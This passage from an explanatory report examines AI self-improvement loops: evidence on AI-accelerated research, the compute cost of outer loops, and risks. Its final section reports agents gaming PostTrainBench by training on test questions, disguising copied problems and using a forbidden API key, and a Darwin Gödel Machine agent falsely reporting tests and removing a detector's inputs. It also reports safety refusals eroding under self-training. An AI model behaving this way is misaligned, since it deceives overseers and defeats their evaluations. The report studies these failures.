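One accepted change added a rule that penalizes programs whose scores look like lucky outliers, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which program the agent picked. Another change repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one of them failed. The repair was sensible, but it means that the agent could affect its own evaluation, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the repaired script. The held-out benchmarks don't have this problem.

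### Less reward hacking, in 38 cases

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned reward hacking, which they defined as a measured gain that did not carry over to real use. They asked each agent to speed up small programs for graphics chips, timed the programs in isolation, and then used them in complete training runs to see whether the speed-up remained.

The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, although the outer loop never measured it. With 38 cases per agent, the drop from the starting agent to step 85 is from 21 cases to 12. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 45 percentage points, so there is some evidence of a decrease, but its size is very uncertain. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, which they probably aren't, because each case pairs a program with a model and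 the same program can appear in more than one case.

The human-built agent scored 39%, or 15 cases. A difference of three cases is too small to show that the final agent cheats less than Weco's product.

### The ignition test

Testing the third claim requires an improved agent to do the rewriting itself. Srikanth and colleagues call this the ignition test. They started six new 50-step runs from the research agent found at step 47. That agent also ran the outer loop in three of the runs, while the human-built agent ran it in the other three.

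The average final gr ades were 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent's runs got close to their final level sooner, after about 20 steps compared with about 40. But with three runs per agent, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Matching two years of engineering without any obvious loss of quality is respectable, but it isn't evidence that the discovered agent is better at improving systems.

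The test might have missed a real difference. The average final grades in both groups were close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached, so these tasks may leave little room for higher grades. If so, a better improver would reach the same grade, only faster. The test also didn't include the simple starting agent running the outer loop, a comparison needed to find out whether improvement made this agent a better improver than it used to be.

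More runs would help, but they take a long time. If the discovered agent were better by one standard deviation of the results across runs, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 16 runs on each side of the comparison. If a 50-step run takes half as long as the main run did, those 32 runs would need 128 days of running time, compared with about 24 for the current test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests this more directly, because its improved agents write the next changes. Its coding agents went from solving 20% of a set of real software problems to solving 50%, and the full system beat a control in which the starting agent wrote every change. This is evidence that the later agents were better at making changes. But the changes were themselves code, so the later agents may have done better partly because their edits caused fewer failures, and that kind of improvement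 stops once nearly every edit works.

Later systems in this line separate the ability to improve from the ability to do the task. Srikanth and colleagues cite one that chooses which agent to modify based on how well each agent's descendants have scored, which makes sense only if an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its successors will be. *Hyperagents*, in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure for making changes, beat its own control with a fixed proposer, and the improved procedures also helped in other domains. Of the results with agents, these are the best support for the third claim. But this type of control compares later agents with the first one, so it doesn't show that each generation gains more than the last, as compounding would require.

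### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-funded loops are at AI companies, where each generation of models helps build the next. Unlike AIDE², these loops still include researchers and managers, who set the goals and budgets. The number of researchers also keeps growing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one such company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

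METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
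| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

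METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would still be running at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

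Readers can't check the most important inference, that AI caused the faster progress. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Public confidence in the 80% figure therefore depends on trust in METR's judgment. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, but it gave METR free use of its models.

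Anthropic's figures from August were close to METR's. Its public report that month said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

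### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI. As part of a proposal for pacing AI development, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict unseen text taken from OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

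*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. When compute grows at a steady rate, loss normally falls ever more slowly, so a sharp speed-up needs an explanation.

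The factor of seven may be so large partly because the earlier rate was unusually low. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by only about 0.07 in a little over three years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounted for 0.08, so later models can't have improved on GPT-4 much, on average, until 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for the standstill. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept having ideas and its supply of compute kept growing. Around March 2026 it fixed the problems, and a new model brought together two years of research. Larger runs on the spare compute followed. The loss would then fall steeply for a while even if AI had contributed nothing. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but argues that it is the explanation others have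 to beat.

Pachocki's forecast fits this reading fairly well. He wrote that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If that wave hasn't come yet, AI discoveries probably didn't cause most of the fall in 2026, although AI could still have helped by writing code and running experiments.

Better data is another possible cause. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly datasets and yearly training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. A loss curve does not show whether a company's data improved because AI filtered it or because the company bought more of it.

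The loss record and METR's index also measure different things. Pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. The index includes that stage because it scores finished models. Speed-ups in the two measures at different companies could therefore have different causes.

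### Early compounding or several changes at once?

The most detailed public argument for compounding is Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two.

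The calculation is based on the idea that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that compute, so their growth rates add. Suppose compute and efficiency each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so software would have to improve three times as fast as before. If efficiency had originally contributed twice as much as compute, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

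Finding better software takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With the same experimental compute, doubling that rate would take four times as much work, and tripling it would take nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra therefore estimates about 10 times, though very uncertainly, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

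If this is right, a steady rate of progress could hide rapidly growing help from AI. Better models would speed up the researchers further, and the next models would arrive sooner. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The speed-up exceeded the forecast of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

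Cotra's figure of 10, however, is how much AI would have to help if it caused the doubling, not a measurement of how much it does help. The figure also depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. Tripling the rate of discovery would take 4.8 times the work if researchers' work mattered more and the exponent were 0.7, but 39 times the work if the exponent were 0.3.

The direct evidence about researchers' output is weaker. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa's estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's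 colleagues disagree with the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people judge such speed-ups poorly.

A rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company adopted a better training method later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. It trained these with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company's progress roughly followed a straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents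 of that time weren't good enough.

The research group Epoch AI found a related pattern in the earlier acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth. That measure came from a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, a format that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This suggests that the speed-up came largely from the new training and was strongest on the kinds of task it covered.

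Model size could also explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump from a larger model would be a one-off gain, but the faster growth afterward could still reflect help from AI.

More than one of these explanations may be partly true. METR thinks that other factors contributed to the break in late 2025 and that AI is now the main reason the faster pace continues. On the public evidence, AI assistance very probably speeds up research at these companies, and it may already be a large part of why progress is faster. The evidence for compounding is much weaker. METR's index and OpenAI's loss record each cover about a year or less since the break, and the published estimate for each describes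 a single change from one steady rate to a faster one. Compounding should make the rate keep rising, even without faster growth in compute or staff, while a one-time change of method should lead to a steady rate, or one that falls as the benefit runs out.

A company could run something like the ignition test on itself by giving randomly chosen research teams an older model for a few months, keeping compute and staff the same, and comparing how much they and the other teams improve training. This would separate AI's contribution from other changes that year, although the teams would have to be large enough, and the test long enough, to distinguish the difference from chance. Waiting for more points on the existing curves is easier but may not settle the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities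 most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

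## What does the outer loop cost, and when does it pay?

An outer loop pays for itself when the runs that use its result have saved more than the search cost. Let C be the cost of the search, c the cost of one ordinary training run, and s the fraction of that cost that the result saves. Each later run saves s·c, so the loop pays once the number of later runs exceeds

C / (s · c)

Suppose a search uses 10,000 GPU-hours and finds a method that cuts the compute for a 100-GPU-hour training run by 10%. Each run then saves 10 GPU-hours, so it takes 1,000 runs to save as much compute as the search used. For a company whose runs take 100,000 GPU-hours, a 10% saving would recover that compute in one run, and a 1% saving would recover it in ten.

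Bigger runs help recover the 10,000 GPU-hours only if the gain carries over to them, and gains often shrink as models grow. The table shows how many runs it takes to recover those hours under three assumptions.

| GPU-hours per run | Saving stays at 10% | Saving halves with each tenfold increase in run cost | Saving falls tenfold with each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
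| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 8 | 1,000 |

In the last column, each run saves 10 GPU-hours regardless of its size, so scale doesn't help. If the gain disappears or reverses on large models, no number of large runs will recover the compute used by the outer loop.

### Estimating the saving

The fraction s should measure time or money, not training steps. An optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps but takes 5% longer per step uses 0.90 × 1.05 = 94.5% of the original time, so it saves only 5.5%. Metz and colleagues argue that replacing a learned optimizer with a simpler rule that has less overhead could free up time for more steps or more careful tuning.

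The saving also depends on what the method replaces. A method that looks 10% faster than a badly tuned baseline may save nothing for someone who already has good settings, but one that removes the need for tuning can save several whole runs. Rezk and colleagues also point out that only savings on new tasks count, because the outer loop has already found good solutions to the tasks it trained on.

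C should also include failed searches. If one project in four produces a usable method, the gains from that method have to cover all four projects, and a better method may replace it before they do.

### The known bills

Published compute figures usually cover only the final search. The table includes two small learned optimizers, Celo (2025) and its successor, Celo2, for comparison with the large projects.

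| System | Reported compute | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months | Earlier, smaller versions; staff time |
| Disco57 | 65,536 TPU core-hours (1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours) | Failed or preliminary searches; staff time |
| Disco103 | 122,880 TPU core-hours (2,048 cores for 60 hours) | Failed or preliminary searches; staff time |
| SEAL, facts from passages | 24 GPU-hours (two rounds of about 6 hours on two H100s) | Abandoned training methods; tuning; staff time |
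| SEAL, puzzles | 2–3 GPU-hours | Finding puzzles the model could learn to solve; staff time |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | Development experiments; staff time |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Development experiments; tuning on each new task; staff time |

These units can't simply be added or converted. VeLO's chips came from three generations, and most were spare chips Google had designed for running models rather than training them. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that VeLO took about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, but this looks too high. Every chip would have had to average about 300 trillion operations a second. Google's fastest chip at the time peaked at 275 trillion, and training tiny models rarely gets close to the peak.

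Even so, the compute used to train VeLO is very hard to recover with small models. Training it took about 2.9 million TPU-hours, and each task in its main benchmark takes less than an hour on one chip. If VeLO trained all such models four times as fast as Adam, it would save at most 45 minutes per run and need about 3.9 million runs to break even. If each VeLO run also replaced a search over 15 learning rates, a job would shrink from 15 hours to 15 minutes, and VeLO would break even after about 200,000 jobs.

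Training large models with VeLO could have saved as much compute as the outer loop used much sooner, but VeLO did badly on the largest models and showed no consistent gain in the tests by Rezk and colleagues. If s is zero or negative on the tasks people care about, the outer loop never saves as much compute as it used.

Metz and colleagues had enough compute for only one full-scale run, so nobody knows how much a second run's result would have differed. They changed the batch size, learning rate and mix of tasks by hand during the run, and they describe the process as ad hoc and hard to replicate. They also reserved about 100 chips just to test the optimizer during meta-training.

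For small projects, staff time can cost far more than compute. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, SEAL's 24 GPU-hours cost $72, which would buy about half an hour of a researcher's time at the rate METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun. In loops that use coding agents, the language model is an additional cost.

### Why the search costs so much

Ordinary training gets a learning signal from each batch of data, while an outer loop may need a whole training run for one score. Each round of SEAL's passage experiment took 750 fine-tuning runs. Zweiger and colleagues report that evaluating one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds. By contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning for language models can often score an answer with a simple text match.

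If a loop tests n candidates with m seeds each, and each test costs a fraction f of a full run, the search costs n·m·f·c. Dividing by s·c gives a break-even point of

n · m · f / s

The number of later runs needed to break even doesn't depend on how much compute a full run uses. If the outer loop tests 100 candidates with four seeds each, and the result saves 10% of the compute in each later run, full-length tests save compute overall only after more than 4,000 later runs. If each test uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run, the break-even point falls to four later runs.

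Meta-gradients avoid testing many separate candidates, but they need a lot of memory. Tracing how a setting affected the final loss requires going back through every inner step, using the weights, the optimizer's running averages, and the activations (the intermediate values the network computed) from each one. If the activations took up 40 GB per step and everything else 4 GB, storing eight steps would take 8 × 44 = 352 GB.

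The usual remedy, checkpointing, saves the weights and running averages from each step but recomputes the activations when needed. The eight steps then take 40 + 8 × 4 = 72 GB, but some of the computation has to be done twice.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduce this further with a method called MixFlow-MG. All five researchers also worked on DiscoRL. A meta-gradient repeatedly needs the product of a vector v and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Standard software computes it by running backpropagation through another backpropagation, which means storing the intermediate results of the inner one. But H is symmetric, so the same product can be written as

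Hv = d/dε ∇L(θ + εv), at ε = 0

This is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. The computer can calculate this rate alongside the gradient and discard intermediate results as it goes. The result is still the exact gradient, so the method adds no bias.

Kemaev and colleagues tested it on language models with 57 million to 306 million weights. The memory used for temporary results fell by about 75% or more in 80% of the set-ups, and by over 90% in the best cases. Running time fell by up to 25%, with a median of 12%. Part of the gain came from saving each inner gradient instead of recomputing it, which they did not do for the baseline.

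The tenfold reduction applies to temporary memory, and the checkpoints still grow with the number of inner steps. In the example above, it would cut activations from 40 GB to 4 GB, but the total would only halve, from 72 GB to 36 GB. A thousand inner steps would still need 4,000 GB of checkpoints. The main tests used two to eight inner steps, so MixFlow-MG makes larger models feasible, but memory limits still push researchers to judge a training policy over a short stretch of training.

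The break-even point also falls only modestly if the loop does the same work as before. A 12% cut in the loop's running time lowers a break-even point of 1,000 runs to 880.

### Stopping early and starting small

Early stopping saves much more. Suppose a loop starts 64 candidates, trains each for 1/64 of a full run, and keeps the better half. It then trains each survivor to twice its previous total and halves the number again, repeating until one candidate completes its run. The first stage takes the equivalent of one full run and each of the other six takes half a run, so the loop uses four full runs of training instead of the 64 needed to train every candidate to the end.

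The risk is short-horizon bias, because a candidate that would have won at the end may lose in the first round. A limit on training length has a similar effect. In the puzzle experiment, Zweiger and colleagues discarded any self-edit that needed more than 375 training steps. This kept the loop's compute manageable, but SEAL could not learn to choose a slower configuration even if it worked better.

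Meta-training a learned optimizer can take less compute if the outer loop updates the optimizer before an inner run has finished. Celo2's outer loop updates every 50 inner steps, while its inner runs average about 630 steps, so waiting for each run to end would take nearly 13 times as many steps per update. In a small experiment, Metz and colleagues found that gradually lengthening the runs, as they did for VeLO, made meta-training more efficient than using full-length runs from the start. Ending with full-length runs also reduces the bias that short runs introduce.

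Small proxy models can save even more compute. Celo2's meta-training covered about 40 million inner steps in 4.5 GPU-hours because the models were tiny, and the resulting rule remained stable on a language model about a million times larger. But Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each large-scale test, so using Celo2 takes more compute than those 4.5 GPU-hours. They also tried seven for AdamW, so the comparison between the two is fair.

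The less compute a proxy test takes relative to a full run, the less accurate it has to be to be worth using. As calculated earlier, the best of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. If the correlation between proxy scores and full-scale results is r, choosing the best of 100 by proxy score gives an average full-scale gain of 2.5r standard deviations, assuming normally distributed results and no noise in the full-scale tests. If a proxy test takes a fifth of the compute of a full run, 100 proxy tests take as much compute as 20 full runs, so the proxy is better only if r is above about 0.75. If it takes a hundredth, the same compute allows only one full run, so any positive correlation makes the proxy better.

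The proxy tasks also have to resemble the tasks that matter. Running times for VeLO's possible training tasks varied by up to four orders of magnitude, so Metz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how long each task would take and used it to favor fast ones. That kept the compute for meta-training manageable but gave the optimizer less training on the large models, where its savings would have been most valuable. Testing the winning method at full scale before relying on it takes little compute compared with the search.

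### The RSI Tax

Agents that improve between tasks have the same problem, and it is easier to measure because language-model use can be counted in tokens. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared six methods on a stream of tasks, scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. It defines the "RSI Tax" as the tokens an agent uses to improve itself, including those used on attempts it later rejects.

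All six methods leave the model's weights fixed. One doesn't learn at all. The simplest method that does learn keeps a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revises the note based on recent failures, without testing whether the new version is better. The other four store strategies, write reusable skills, or rewrite the harness.

The researchers ran each method with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on 105 software repository tasks and 89 terminal tasks. The table shows the mean accuracy and total tokens over the four combinations of model and task set.

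| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share of RSI Tax spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | – |
| ReasoningBank | Stored strategies | 53.6% | 1.00 billion | 0% |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| Meta-Harness | Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| RRSI | Harness, with a penalty on benchmark-specific edits | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |
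| Note-keeping | One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0% |

Note-keeping matched or beat EvoSkill, Meta-Harness and RRSI in all four combinations and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Most of the difference in tokens came from verification, which is rerunning the agent on earlier tasks to compare versions of its skills or harness.

The token gap is far too large to be luck, but the accuracy ranking is less certain. Each method had one run per combination, on one ordering of the tasks. Out of 388 tasks, note-keeping solved 18 more than no learning and only eight more than Meta-Harness, and chance could account for gaps of that size.

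Under the break-even rule, the methods that used many tokens on improvement were far from recovering them. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than note-keeping, with similar accuracy, but it used 578 million tokens on improvement. If it had stopped searching and kept the same saving, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to catch up, 19 times as many as the benchmark contains. On the repository tasks with GPT-6 Luna, note-keeping used 0.4 million tokens on improvement and 23 million fewer than no learning while doing the tasks. The average saving from about two tasks was enough to offset the tokens used on improvement.

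Some of the tokens used for verification are due to how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods. The original EvoSkill tests new skills on a fixed set of tasks, while their version also retested its old skills whenever the recent tasks changed. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, this retesting alone used 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. The methods that tested their changes used only two or four recent tasks at a time, too few to tell a real improvement from a lucky result.

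The saving in money may also be smaller than the saving in tokens. About 98% of the tokens that EvoSkill and Meta-Harness used for improvement were input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens, especially when the provider can reuse text it has already processed.

These results apply to training loops only by analogy, because the experiment didn't change any weights. Training loops also spend much of their budget testing candidates, but a weight update has different costs and benefits. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that text added to a harness uses tokens every time the agent runs, while an ability trained into the weights does not. If an addition adds k to the cost of each run, the saving in the break-even rule becomes s·c − k. The paper proposes training useful additions into the model and then removing them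 from the harness.

Tan and colleagues also found that 69% of 45 self-improving systems used targets a machine could check, such as software tests. They describe such checks as free, but only the grading is. The agent still has to attempt the task again, and those attempts made verification so expensive in the RSI Tax experiment.

### When a 1% saving is enough

A much smaller gain can also be worthwhile. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs and automatic tests select the best versions. The company reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training code. That part of the code ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

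Google doesn't publish the size of its training runs, but suppose one takes 10 million chip-hours. A 1% saving would then be 100,000 chip-hours, so a single run would recover the compute used by a search of that size. Someone training models that take 100 chip-hours each would need 100,000 runs to recover it.

The candidates were also much easier to test than a new optimizer or learning rule. The faster code does essentially the same arithmetic, so a short timing test can show whether it helps, without training a model to the end. The gain doesn't depend on how the model learns, so it is much less likely to disappear late in training.

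People still have to set up the search and check its results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers typically built a test environment, ran a small search, and worked out why held-out results lagged behind the score the search was optimizing. They then ran a larger search and fixed the new computing bottlenecks it exposed. Weeks of such work would cost little compared with 1% of a Gemini training run, but far more than 1% of almost any other developer's run.

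## What can go wrong when a system changes its own learning?

An outer loop can save more compute than it takes and still produce a system that nobody should use. The loop keeps any change that raises the score, so it can reward cheating, and it does nothing to preserve good behavior that the score doesn't measure. When one version of the system helps train the next, it can also pass on its faults.

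### Cheating on the score

Some of the best-documented cases come from PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent has ten hours to post-train a small model. Its rules forbid training on the benchmark's test questions, submitting a model other than the one supplied, and changing the evaluation code. Rank and colleagues had another AI agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, inspect the code from each run for violations. When they extended the evaluation to more agents, the inspecting agent flagged test material in the training data 23 times, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of those flags, in 84 runs.

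Some agents loaded the test set. One repeated 448 science questions ten times so that its model would memorize them, and said so in a code comment. Others copied test questions into supposedly synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot. The same agent also looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at those failures, which is closer to teaching to the test than to copying it.

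Two other agents broke the rules after long runs of failure. Kimi K2.5 could not get its own model to produce sensible text, so it submitted the developer's finished model and admitted this in a comment. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was given an OpenAI key for the evaluation and told not to use it for anything else. It acknowledged the rule after about two and a half hours, but used the key to generate training data at around hour seven. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. If so, the agent forgot the rule rather than defied it, but a loop based only on the score would reward the violation in either case.

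Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The sample of agents is too small to establish a trend, and the AI judge may have missed some violations or flagged runs that had none.

Giving flagged runs the base model's score is a reasonable penalty in a ranking but a weak one in a loop that learns from its scores. On the programming benchmark, the base models average 12.8% and the models trained by Opus 4.6 average 24.7%. If undetected cheating scored 90%, a system that cheated would still average more than 24.7% unless the judge caught about 85% of attempts.

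In the Darwin Gödel Machine project, the system interfered with a check on its own behavior. Its coding agent sometimes reported running software tests that it hadn't run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with code that detected false reports. One version got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the information the detector relied on.

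A self-improvement loop doesn't have to make reward hacking worse. AIDE²'s research agents seemed to do less of it after improvement, possibly because the outer loop graded them on hidden data, so tricks that raised only the visible score didn't improve their grades.

### Losing behavior that the score leaves out

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A loop that trains a model to program better rarely includes such requests in its score, so the model can start refusing fewer of them without the score falling. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of unintended change "misevolution".

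The tests used models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model learns by solving programming tasks it writes itself. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to two sets of harmful requests and the percentage of malicious-code requests refused, before and after self-training.

| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
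| 14 billion weights, base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7 billion weights, coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14 billion weights, coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell, and so did all four scores on another set of harmful requests. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so chance could explain part of its smallest drop. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, so its drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points are far too large to come from the choice of requests.

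It is less clear that self-generated data caused the loss. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety training. A useful control would be to train the same models for as long on programming tasks written by people. Two of the four models were base models, which had little safety training to lose.

Similarly, an agent that operates a computer completed 55.3% of the unsafe tasks in a test after training on tasks chosen to target its own failures, up from 39.5% before. In one example, the original agent refused to help put a frightening image into an ordinary video to scare viewers, but the retrained agent went ahead.

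An agent can also lose safety behavior when only its harness changes. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarize strategies from its past work and use them on later tasks. Its language model, with 480 billion weights, stayed the same. After three rounds, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%.

These losses can be gradual or sudden. Absolute Zero's safety scores declined steadily over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and got a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed by round 60. An average over the whole run would not show such a sudden drop.

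*SEABench* measures safety failures in personal assistants that can rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. One assistant built a tool that hid private details only when asked to, so a later task could expose them by default. Assistants that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unchanged copies failed none.

That comparison overstates the difference, because the researchers' software searched for tests that the changed assistant would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Across all 3,435 candidate tests the software tried, the changed assistants failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). These figures still come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often an assistant would cause harm in ordinary use, but they do support the claim that self-modification made failures more common. The changed assistants were also more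 useful, completing 47.2% of the 720 tasks, while the unchanged ones completed 35.7%.

### Passing errors to successors

A fault in one model matters more if that model produces the training material for the next. Suppose an undesirable trait appears in 1% of a model's answers, and each round of self-training raises the odds of the trait by a fifth. After one round the rate is only about 1.2%, which a small test would probably miss, but after 20 rounds it is 28%.

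*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a loop of this type. In self-distillation, a model answers with extra text in its prompt, such as feedback, and then trains to give similar answers without that text. The trained model becomes the teacher for the next round. The researchers started with models that responded safely to the harmful requests used in training, and they added only harmless text to the prompts. In the most affected versions, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for a Qwen model and from 26% to 94% for a Phi model, each with 14 billion weights.

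The damaged models kept their performance on mathematics and on following instructions, so a loop that tested only those abilities would have accepted them. The effect also appeared when a simulated user gave friendly feedback and accepted the model's refusals, and it was generally worse in larger models.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The headline figures are close to a worst case, because they show each model at the point in training where it did worst on safety, and because random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. But particular harmless prompts did, so removing openly harmful requests from the training data isn't enough to rule it out.

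Code can carry errors forward as well. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that they might build a tool to solve, then a related task in which careless use of that tool would be dangerous. Across eight language models, an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely. In some of these cases the tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A tool's flaws are visible in its code, unlike faults in a model's weights, which usually show up only in behavior.

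### Aims that training did not intend

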